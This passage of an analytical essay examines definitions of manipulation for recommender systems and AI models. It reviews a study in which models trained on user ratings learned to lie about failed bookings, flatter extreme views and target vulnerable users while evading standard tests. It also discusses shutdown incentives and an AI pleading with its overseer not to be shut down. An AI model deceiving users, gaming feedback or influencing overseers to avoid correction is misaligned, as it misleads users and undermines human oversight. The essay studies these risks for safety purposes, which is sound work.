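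The definition covers open guilt trips as well as hidden tricks. It also covers many other cases, such as a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview to impress the panel and probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals any reason to hire him. Klenk can accept this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself, and he thinks parents often manipulate young children permissibly. Surprisingly, the definition can also count the AI in Honest plea as manipulating its overseer with sound arguments. The arguments do reveal reasons to her, but if the AI would have used flattery just as readily, it was indifferent to whether they did.

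On Klenk's account, a manipulator is indifferent to people's reasons but still has an aim. A recommender system is indifferent to its users' reasons because nothing in its training refers to them, so whether it manipulates them depends on whether it has an aim.

### Who could intend what a feed does?

Suppose Alice's feed shows her party photographs because people like her tend to click on concert advertisements afterwards. Graff considers whether the company, its staff or the algorithm has a manipulative intention, and finds a difficulty in attributing one to each of them.

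Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and most theories of group intention reduce it to the intentions of individuals. We might infer a company's intentions from its policies and statements, but companies control their statements carefully, and these tend to be too vague. Critics have cited Google's advice to "consider multiple monetization models" as evidence of a manipulative intention. Graff answers that the advice does not specify what kind of influence would bring in the money. The staff may be no easier to blame, because a company can sometimes foresee a harm that none of its employees could have foreseen alone. Graff also thinks it unwise to rest a case against social media companies on the algorithm's intentions, because it is disputed whether machines have any.

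The problem is smaller once the company finds out. If its engineers learn that the feed is narrowing people's tastes and leave it running because clicks are up, the company is at least reckless in Baron's sense. But it would be strange if the feed began to manipulate people only when the engineers learned about its effect, since the effect itself had not changed.

Jessica Pepp and colleagues avoid this result by proposing that something a person, institution or machine does is manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence people in that way. Brandon would have sent the same message if Alice had been cheerful, so her mood does not explain it. The feed shows Alice the photographs because such photographs have made similar users click. Their blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* introduces the idea and uses a case like Brandon's to show why dropping intention altogether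 would make the definition too broad.

Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This is a good objection to using the test in court but a weaker one to the definition, because we often cannot discover people's intentions either. We can also know why training produced a general pattern without being able to explain each post.

The flower's scent is there partly because it influences bees, but few people would say that the flower manipulates them in the sense that interests moral philosophers. Pepp and colleagues don't have to say so either, because they give only a necessary condition for manipulation, but they still need to explain which influences count.

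Some philosophers apply Baron's vice of excessive influence to technology, so that an app could be manipulative because it steers its users too much or in the wrong ways. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and explains manipulated behaviour by an injustice, which technology can enable without having intentions. On this account, we would have to decide whether the feed treats its users unjustly, which may be the harder question, before we could say that they had been manipulated.

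Graff leaves open whether the feed manipulates anyone. He proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This negligence standard gives regulators someone to hold responsible, but it does not specify what an engineer should change in the system.

### Benefit in place of intention

Engineers can inspect the objective on which they train a system, and Kenton and colleagues used this to replace intention with benefit. On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that meets two conditions:

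1. The response benefits the agent.
2. It has at least one of these causes: the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or she was under pressure because the agent would impose a cost on her for refusing.

The second condition joins the three main families of philosophical accounts with "or". The first condition is new. A response benefits the agent if it leads to a higher reward or a lower loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Kenton and colleagues adapted the idea from biologists, who define deception among animals by what the signaller gains because they cannot ask animals what they intended. Biologists have to estimate this gain from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, whereas developers chose the training objective themselves.

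Requiring that a system benefit from misleading people also excludes some accidents, as requiring intention did. If a chatbot gives a false answer at random and gains nothing from it, this is an error rather than manipulation. The distinction is useful in practice because developers may never remove every error, but they can try to design systems that do not benefit from misleading people.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is too broad. It includes jokes that depend on a brief false belief, stories that play on the emotions, and frightening pictures that persuade people to stop smoking. They defend this as a safety measure, since they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide which of it to prevent.

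The definition is also too narrow in one respect. Language models first learn to predict text from the internet, which contains plenty of emotional blackmail, so a model might reproduce a guilt trip simply because it is a familiar way to continue the conversation. The user's giving in does not reduce the model's loss, so the response falls outside the definition, although the words and their effect on her may be the same as in a case that meets it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we have to examine the whole training setup, including the data, not just the objective.

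The Honest plea case does not count as manipulation, as long as the overseer weighs the arguments properly and the AI does not threaten her. The Drifting feed case is less clear. The extra clicks benefit the recommender, but it is hard to say whether a narrower taste is a faulty mental state, since someone who now watches only chess videos may be happy with the change.

### Incentives and influence diagrams

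Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An earlier version of their paper used the first three to define a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The published version treats the axes as elements a definition might include, reviews the problems with each, and reports that there is no consensus definition.

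A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers draw causal influence diagrams, which have separate kinds of nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about its environment, and what training rewards. Arrows show what affects what. In Drifting feed, one path runs from the choice of post directly to an immediate click. Another runs from the choice of post through the user's tastes to later clicks. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path from its decision to its reward passes through that thing. The recommender has such an incentive over the user's tastes if its reward includes later clicks.

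Suppose a recommender system can start by showing a user either a balanced post or a sensational one. She clicks on the balanced post with probability 0.6, and it doesn't change her tastes. She clicks on the sensational post with probability 0.5, and it narrows her tastes. At the next step, she clicks with probability 0.6 if her tastes are unchanged and 0.9 if they have narrowed.

| First post | Clicks expected at step one | Clicks expected at step two | Total |
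|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sensational | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A recommender that learns to maximise only the next click will choose the balanced post, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. One that learns to maximise clicks over both steps will choose the sensational post, because it loses 0.1 expected clicks now but gains 0.3 later. This holds even if it gives later clicks less weight, as long as a click at step two counts for more than a third of a click at step one. The difference grows with the number of steps. If the narrowing lasted and the probabilities stayed the same, ten steps would bring 8.6 expected clicks after a sensational start and 6 after a balanced one.

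Carroll and colleagues report that large platforms have considered optimising for long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. This could backfire. Although a recommender with a longer horizon has less incentive to trick people into one disappointing click, it has more incentive to change them so that they click more often.

A diagram shows that a path exists, but not whether a system would gain by using it. If narrowing raised the later probability only to 0.65, the sensational start would bring 1.15 clicks in total and the two-step learner would choose the balanced start. Even when there is a gain, a system with too little data or training may never discover it, so the incentive may have no effect. Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive, because a system with random settings could behave the same way by chance.

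It can also be unclear what the nodes should be. The example treats "tastes" as one thing, separate from beliefs and moods, but a person's dislike of a politician may be all three. The system may divide up the world differently from the researchers who draw the diagram.

### Can a recommender intend anything?

While a recommender is learning, it tries posts more or less at random, and some of them will change people. Carroll and colleagues include intent as an axis partly to separate such accidents from systematic behaviour. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean to attribute a mind to the system or to excuse its designers.

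Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer a more exact test. Roughly, a system intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected utility according to its own model of the world. The two-step recommender passes if its model contains the numbers above. But this means only that it intended to show the sensational post, and we want to know whether it intended to narrow the user's tastes.

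Under Henry Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Two recommenders can differ on this test even if both choose the same sensational post and their users cannot tell them apart. One might predict clicks using a model of how posts change tastes, while the other has no such model and has only learned from experience that starting with a sensational post leads to 1.4 clicks. The first may intend to narrow tastes, but the second does not, because it does not foresee any effect on tastes.

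Many recommenders and language models are hard to classify in this way, because any model of the world they have is implicit in millions or billions of numbers. Carroll and colleagues therefore also discuss a behavioural test from later work by Kenton and others, who define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose we retrained the two-step recommender on users whose tastes never changed. The sensational start would then bring only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks, so the recommender would learn to choose the balanced post. The narrowing therefore helps to explain why the original recommender behaves as it does, which is what Pepp and colleagues require for manipulation, whether or not the recommender has a model of tastes. The test is hard to run in practice, because nobody can supply real users whose tastes stay fixed, and simulated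 users may not respond as real ones do.

### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. This mainly concerns whether the mechanism of influence is hidden. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, using the familiar argument that open influence must be either persuasion or coercion. Guilt trips are a counterexample to this claim, as they are to other views that require hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the axes to European law, more cautiously treats covertness as a useful but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

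Asking people whether they noticed the influence can be an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may be wrong about how a system works and the question can prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test whether users can predict what the system will do. But almost everybody would do badly on such a test with a modern recommender, including many of the engineers who built it, so nearly all recommendation would count as covert. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a person has to know for influence not to be covert: that a system is operating, how it makes decisions, or how it was trained.

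Measuring harm requires a comparison. Under one definition, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. The simplest comparison is with the user before she saw the feed, but people change anyway, and some changes are good, as when a news recommender corrects a false belief. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how her preferences would have shifted naturally, without the recommender. It is unclear what that alternative should be, because she might have seen posts in order of date, used a competitor's app or gone for a walk, and each would have left her with different preferences.

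Some writers avoid these judgements by counting all intentional influence on users as manipulation. That definition absurdly includes a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. Such a program is useful only because it changes what students believe, and the students may have asked it to.

### Making the change worthless

Developers can try to remove an incentive by limiting what a system can do or by penalising it for influencing people. They can also leave the influence possible but stop rewarding it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for the parts of a person that a system should have no incentive to change. Their method uses a path-specific objective, which rewards effects along some paths in the influence diagram and ignores effects that pass through the delicate state.

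In the example, the objective would score step two using the click probabilities of a user whose tastes had not changed. The balanced start still scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the sensational start now scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The recommender therefore chooses the balanced post, even though its objective covers both steps and the sensational post would actually produce more clicks. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding the incentive, because the system optimises as if a false causal model were true.

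This removes a reason to narrow users' tastes but doesn't prevent the narrowing. If the sensational post had a 0.65 chance of an immediate click, it would score 1.25 and be chosen, and users' tastes would narrow as a side effect. The narrowing would no longer help to explain the choice, so it would not be manipulation by the standard of Pepp and colleagues, though the effect on users would be the same.

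The designer also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate and what counts as leaving them unchanged. If the designer protects tastes but not moods, the recommender can still gain by making people angry. The mathematics program, however, has no incentive to teach if everything is protected. To score the system on an unchanged user, the designer also needs to know how that user would have behaved, which is the same comparison problem that makes harm difficult to measure.

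A more troubling problem is that a company can select for manipulation even when none of its recommenders has an incentive to change users' tastes. Suppose it trains several recommenders to maximise only the next click, and every month it keeps the one whose users clicked most. Some will by chance change tastes in ways that lead to more clicks, and the company will keep those. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and adjustment can push systems towards long-term manipulation in this way. A developer who inspected only the objective would not detect the problem.

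One proposal is to ask users what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and, after they have changed, whether they approve of the change. This would base the judgement on users' own standards. The second question is less reliable than the first, because changing someone's tastes may also make them approve of the change.

### Training on a user's approval

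Language models can face similar incentives when developers train them on users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what such training would produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to produce more replies like those in the best-rated ones and fewer like those in the worst-rated. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

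About 128,000 opening situations fell into four groups:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and rated it well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip.
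- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

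These results involve more than one incentive. The therapy conversations ended after one reply, so the model gained by telling users what they already wanted to hear, without needing to change them. The third group fits the influence diagram much better, because the model's advice affected what the user did, which then affected the later rating. The researchers called the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserved "tampering" for deeper or more lasting changes to people, such as changes to their values.

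The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background notes about their character, encouraged their harmful habits, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. One model would respond in opposite ways to two almost identical users if the notes described one as easily convinced and the other as independent. The researchers report that the effect persisted when the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

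This makes the behaviour hard to detect, because a test that leaves out vulnerable users will not show how the model treats them. On standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, the models often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked well. First, they mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

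The experiment also bears on intent. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to manipulate her for her own benefit. If a person wrote this in a diary, we would take it as strong evidence of intention. But the training involved no written reasoning, and other research has found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about intent. The definition by Kenton and colleagues can be applied to the booking scenario without one, because the model's false statement produced a false belief, which led to a better rating.

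The main weakness is that some of the simulated users were unrealistic, which the researchers concede about those who enjoyed taking harmful advice. Training over up to ten steps was also too unstable to show whether longer horizons made the behaviour worse. The 2% result partly addresses the first weakness, since it requires only that a few real people reward bad advice. It does not show how many do, or whether a company's other training would outweigh their ratings.

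More recent work examines how an AI that already has a hidden objective affects people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a finding by Shen and colleagues that agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday conversations about advice. It adapts their manipulative AI to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can protect users. Such experiments can measure effects on people's beliefs, which Williams and colleagues could not do with simulated users, but they do not test whether ordinary training would give an AI a hidden objective.

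*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also includes a hidden objective in its definition of AI manipulation. This definition fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product. It fits Drifting feed less well, because many users know that the feed is optimized for clicks. However, they are unlikely to notice that their tastes are changing, or that this change is one way the feed gets clicks.

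## Influence on the people who oversee an AI

If a recommender narrows its users' tastes, an engineer who notices can retrain it, but that remedy may fail if the AI has also influenced the engineer. Alignment researchers give this case special weight because many plans for safe AI rely on people to watch what a system does, judge whether something is wrong, and correct it. An AI that shapes their judgement can remove this safeguard by making them no longer want to use the off switch, even though it still works and they are free to use it.

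Manipulating an overseer can also do wider damage than, for example, talking a user into a bad purchase, which loses the user some money. If a chatbot talks an overseer out of correcting it, all its other faults stay in place too, including any that nobody has found yet.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why developers might need to correct an AI: they gave it the wrong goal, it drew the wrong lesson from its training examples, or they changed their minds about what they want. The paper adds that the AI might cause such a change of mind by working as intended, for example by helping moral philosophers make progress. Researchers therefore have to say which effects on what overseers want are acceptable, rather than forbid them all.

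### The 2015 requirement

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They required at least four things of it:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
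- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The ban on manipulation responds to an argument that an AI's goal can give it an incentive to manipulate its programmers. Suppose an AI chooses whatever it expects will best achieve a goal U, and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, U*. If they change its goal to U*, it will stop working towards U, so the change is bad by the standard of U. The AI therefore has an incentive to prevent the change, and one way to do so is to affect what the programmers believe. Knowing what they intended does not remove this incentive, because the AI's goal is still U. The argument does not depend on the AI being malicious or afraid of being switched off.

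Soares and colleagues did not define manipulation. Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, repeats their ban on manipulation and applies it especially to features of the AI that might lead its operators to modify it. It adds that a corrigible AI does not obscure its thought processes from its operators.

Soares and colleagues considered the obvious solution, adding a penalty for manipulation to the AI's goal, generally unsatisfactory. The AI would still gain if its programmers wrongly believed its goal was the one they had intended, so it would have an incentive to look for ways to cause that belief without meeting the penalty's definition of manipulation. They thought it a mistake to build a system that searches for such loopholes, even if it finds none. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

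The definition therefore matters more here than in consumer law, where courts can extend an approximate definition when a swindler invents a new trick. If an AI has an incentive to find gaps in the definition and is cleverer than the people who wrote it, those people may not get the chance to repair it.

### An incentive to be left running

Soares and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the AI acts again. The AI scores points for its normal goal unless they press the button, in which case it scores a fixed amount, *c*, for shutting down.

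Suppose an AI that only does its work will score 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. It could instead spend some effort making a press more or less likely, which would reduce its score for the work to 9.

| What the AI does | Chance of a press | Expected score | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | 10 | 11 |
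| Makes a press less likely | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Makes a press more likely | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | 11.7 |

If carrying on scores 10 and shutting down scores only 5, the AI does best by stopping the programmers from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down scores 12, the AI does best by getting them to press it, which could be dangerous because the easiest way may be to do something harmful. If both score 10, the AI gains nothing by influencing the programmers in either direction.

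Soares and colleagues therefore considered making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its button. But they also wanted it to make any systems it builds obedient too, and otherwise to do its job well, and they knew of no proposal that met all their conditions. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* judged that researchers had made little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

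The model does not define manipulation either. It covers any action that has some downside for the AI but makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, and Soares and colleagues pointed out that some of these actions are innocent. For instance, an AI might take extra care to build a safe assistant, which might help convince the programmers that they don't need to shut the AI down.

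### Is an honest plea a failure?

Most philosophical accounts do not count the AI's sound and open arguments in "Honest plea" as manipulation, as long as the AI does not hide its purpose.

The plea may still be a failure of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues set several conditions for the shutdown problem, one of which is that the AI's goal must not give it an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. This condition does not mention manipulation, so it applies whether the AI would use a lie, a locked door or a good argument. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, likewise thinks that an AI that used its "silver tongue" to make someone not want to shut it down would violate what people normally mean by corrigibility, just as if it had disabled the button.

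One reason for this strict view is that a sound argument can be one-sided. There are usually true things to say both for and against shutting down a complicated system. If the AI knows more than its overseer and mentions only what favours its survival, she may make the wrong decision even though everything it told her was true. A flawed AI would also plead to stay on, so pleading is no evidence that an AI works properly.

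The opposing view is that an overseer needs to hear true arguments, including arguments against what she is about to do. Suppose she wants to shut down an AI because she has misread a test result, and the shutdown would interrupt a hospital's records system. An AI that kept quiet to avoid influencing her would be less safe than one that told her about the mistake and the interruption. She would still be in control after listening, because she could still shut the AI down.

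Both views seem partly right, and the shutdown model suggests how to combine them. An AI that gained nothing from staying on could still tell its overseer about the hospital if it was trying to keep her well informed, but it would also tell her about a fault that gave her a reason to shut it down. The AI in Honest plea would tell her about the hospital but might not mention the fault. Its plea is a failure because it would have chosen different truths if they had served its goal better. To discover this, she would have to know what it left out, since checking whether its statements are true would not be enough.

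### A true fact that changes a goal

Alignment researchers often call acceptable influence "counsel". Byrnes, who studies how to build a future AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones, reviewed proposals for distinguishing counsel from manipulation. He was looking for what some researchers call a "True Name", a definition exact enough to hold up when a powerful AI optimises for it. He concluded that there probably isn't one, or at least not one that would help build the kind of AI he studies. Several of the people he criticised replied in the comments.

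One example is enough to test the proposals. Ruth oversees an AI that plans pig farms, and she is about to retrain it only to minimise costs. The AI tells her, truthfully, that the cheapest pens would leave the pigs in pain for most of their lives. She had never thought about this. She cancels the retraining and now wants farms that treat pigs well.

#### What she would have wanted anyway

In 2024, Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. If the AI had said nothing, Ruth would have gone on wanting cheap farms, so her new goal counts against the AI. Harms offered this only as a stopgap, and admitted that it would discourage an AI from helping people to change in ways they would welcome, even by something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy".

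Byrnes objected that the stopgap was worse than Harms thought, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. When he hears that an accident has closed the road home, he takes another road but still wants to get home. By this standard, an AI may tell him about the accident, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless something else has already shifted his values and the stories would help restore them.

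Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he still did not know how to train an AI to respect such an abstract distinction. Harms's reply works well for closed roads. In Ruth's case, the AI changed only her plan if she already cared about animals and did not know about the pens, but it changed her values if the news made her care about pigs for the first time. She had never thought about pigs, so there may be no fact about how much she cared. The rule would also make silence the safe choice whenever the AI was unsure, and many people in Ruth's position would rather have been told.

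#### What she would conclude on reflection

Another possible comparison is with what Ruth would conclude by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. On this view, an AI counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away from it. This answer is more attractive, because if Ruth would have come to care about the pigs after thinking it through, the AI only helped her reach that conclusion sooner.

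Byrnes considers this idea worth pursuing but doubts that reflection has a definite result. Someone with infinite time to think might go mad, and different people might not converge even on true beliefs. He also asks whether an AI that followed this rule would be corrigible now, which seems the most serious worry for oversight. Suppose Ruth orders a shutdown, and the AI predicts that on reflection she would have wanted it to continue. The rule gives the AI a reason to persuade her to withdraw the order, which corrigibility was supposed to prevent.

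One commenter described a proposal, which they attributed to the Alignment Research Center, that does not rely on a single idealised Ruth. The AI would consider a possible future for each action it might take, and would take an action only if Ruth's future selves across all those futures would on the whole approve of it. Suppose an advertisement were so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want to fill the world with paperclips. The Ruth who saw it would be delighted, but nearly all the others would be appalled, so the AI would not show it to her. Most of her future selves would probably be glad that the AI had mentioned the pens. The method requires a way to weigh the future selves against each other. The commenter also expected it to fail for extremely intelligent systems.

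Abram Demski offered a different reply, based on Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should normally trust their own future opinions, with exceptions such as opinions they will hold when drunk. Demski calls a way of changing one's mind legitimate if it deserves this trust. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more of it afterwards, because they do not regard taking it as a legitimate way to acquire a desire. Ruth would probably say in advance that learning about the pens was legitimate. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a better word than "not manipulative" but still not an exact definition. Demski agreed that what makes a change legitimate is probably as complicated as human values.

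#### Not caring what she ends up wanting

An AI could also give Ruth relevant information without aiming at any particular effect on her goals. On this view, the same sentence about the pens could be counsel or manipulation, depending on why the AI said it. It was counsel if the fact was relevant to her decision and the AI would have told her whatever she was likely to do next. But if the AI chose the fact because it would make her cancel the retraining, it manipulated her.

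This fits the problem with Honest plea, and Byrnes says it matches ordinary intuitions well. He rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doubts that an AI of the kind he studies could explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understood. He wants it to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better ways to correct them. Such an AI is trying to change people's beliefs, which affect what they want.

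The best reply in the comments separates understanding from agreement. An AI could try hard to make sure that Ruth fully understood the evidence about the pens. If she did and still wanted cheap farms, the AI would not look for another way to persuade her. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, since a good teacher can care whether students follow an argument without caring whether they accept it.

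The rule does not settle which subjects the AI should explain. Ruth might understand the pigs' pain perfectly and never learn that higher pork prices would hurt poor families. So an AI with a preference about the result could obey the rule in each explanation and still steer her by its choice of topics. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. To prevent it, the AI would also have to be indifferent to the result when choosing what to explain.

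#### Limits on impact

Some researchers want AI systems to avoid unusually large effects on the world. Changing a person's goals tends to have large effects, so a general limit on impact might prevent manipulation without defining it. But Byrnes points out that good advice changes goals too. If changing Ruth's mind would affect a million pigs, a strict limit would stop the AI from telling her about the pens. It might also allow the AI to manipulate her about something trivial, such as the colour of the gates.

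A defender could say that the limit is meant to prevent disasters, not to identify manipulation. One commenter gave up on definitions for this reason and suggested building an AI that cares only about the next five years or so, so that it would settle for modest changes. That might rule out some very ambitious plans, but it would do little to protect an overseer, because talking her out of pressing a button takes only a few minutes.

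#### Learning from people's judgement

An AI may not need a definition of manipulation. Whether people call an interaction counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether it seems good or bad to them, so an AI could learn from many examples which interactions people approve of, and avoid the rest. Most people would presumably approve of telling Ruth about the pens. Byrnes expects researchers who work on language models to find learning from examples the obvious solution, but he declines to comment on language models himself.

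He adds the qualification that people have to judge the interaction beforehand, because someone whom an AI has brainwashed into loving paperclips will be very happy about it afterwards. His main objection is that an AI with some other goal might shift people's judgement little by little, with each step acceptable by the standards of the time, until they approved of something they would once have found appalling.

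One commenter thought this was manageable if the AI's strongest motive was to follow instructions. Ruth could tell it not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases for her to decide. Another replied that the AI might influence which questions she thought to ask. The first commenter answered that an AI that truly wanted to obey her would not try to evade her instruction. That is probably true, but it assumes that developers have already given the AI the right motive, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. If an AI only partly had that motive, Ruth's rulings would still catch some manipulation and give her a record of her earlier standards to compare with her later ones.

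### Does the ordinary idea rest on a mistake about free will?

Byrnes thinks the proposals fail partly because the ordinary idea of manipulation is confused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob was really responsible. According to Byrnes, they trace the action back to somebody's free will, which they imagine has no causes. In this picture, Ahmed acts freely if the action traces back to his own will and is manipulated if it traces back to Bob's.

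But people's desires do have causes, including hunger, upbringing and what they have just read. The more someone knows about these causes, the harder it is to say where a desire began. Byrnes expects that a very capable AI would come to see a person as a system that responds predictably to events. It would then have no use for the ordinary idea of manipulation, so a desire not to manipulate people might not restrain it. He sees a similar pattern in people who become skilled at changing what others want, who mostly go on to use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership.

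Harms replied that Byrnes was rejecting too much. We can say that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room without supposing that it has an uncaused will. In the same way, we can say that a person is steering towards something and that somebody else has interfered. Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, one party communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first.

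Byrnes answered that a particular example may not mention free will, but that the ordinary idea is still associated with it. He also said that his remarks about free will were meant as background, and that his main argument was his review of the proposals.

The critics seem right that manipulation does not depend on uncaused choices. Noggle defines it by the mistakes it induces and Renzo by how it interferes with people's responses to reasons, and both definitions would make sense even if every human decision had a complete physical explanation. But Byrnes's practical problem remains. The commenter's description applies to Bob's lie but is little help with Ruth's case, because she heard nothing false. To decide whether the AI counselled her, Noggle would have to say how much concern for pigs is fitting, and Renzo would have to say what reasons she has. People disagree about both, but an AI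 would need an answer to apply either definition.

The computer scientist John Wentworth gave a more hopeful argument that an exact definition exists. A general intelligence has to break big problems into smaller ones, and it could never finish anything complicated if the parts working on the smaller problems kept overwriting each other's goals. Capable minds must therefore have a way for their parts to cooperate without manipulating each other, and researchers might be able to discover it. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks, for example, that someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party at the back of her mind throughout. Wentworth admitted that his argument shows only that a solution should exist, not what it is.

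### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies have to instruct their models about influence before anyone settles these questions. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI called for models that help users make their own best decisions, in part by "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The new version makes human agency one of its five main values, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

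Under the revised Model Spec's account of ideal reflection, a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user might regret an angry email and help her think about it, but it must not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision". The Spec thus allows an AI to help Ruth reflect but forbids it to act on the conclusion it expects her to reach.

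In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the old, explains that the model breaks the rules if it simply places the order or flatly refuses. It should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait before deciding.

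In a copy of the Spec's text on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI also promises not to let others use its models for "manipulation" or "for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz reports that the revision left these basic commitments unchanged.

The duty towards overseers is new as a separate principle, and no instruction in a conversation can override it. According to 日本時事新聞, the model has to remain corrigible and accept that it may be wrong even when it is confident. It has to cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it. It may not hide or falsify relevant information or obstruct correction, directly or indirectly. The same applies to people's control over future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should say so through proper channels where they exist.

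The AI in Honest plea could apparently comply with this principle if it used a proper channel, left out nothing relevant and accepted the result. OpenAI sides with those who think an overseer should hear true arguments. The ban on hiding information partly answers the worry about one-sided pleas, since the AI would also have to mention the faults that count against it. But the principle governs what a model does, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a system with no incentive to influence the decision. A model could follow every rule and still have that incentive. The Spec also states that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully reflect it.

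Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. Rules have gaps, as Soares and colleagues found with penalties for manipulation. A good character might lead a model to avoid manipulation that no rule had anticipated, but Byrnes worries that motives of this kind are "squishy and slippery" compared with a desire for some definite result. He was writing about AI modelled on the brain, and it is still unclear whether the worry applies to language models.

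## What experiments on AI manipulation measure

The results of an experiment on manipulation depend partly on the definition researchers choose in advance, because it determines what they count. If they count only guilt trips, they will miss a chatbot that misleads people with carefully chosen facts, and if they count every change of opinion, they will include people who changed their minds for good reasons.

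### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

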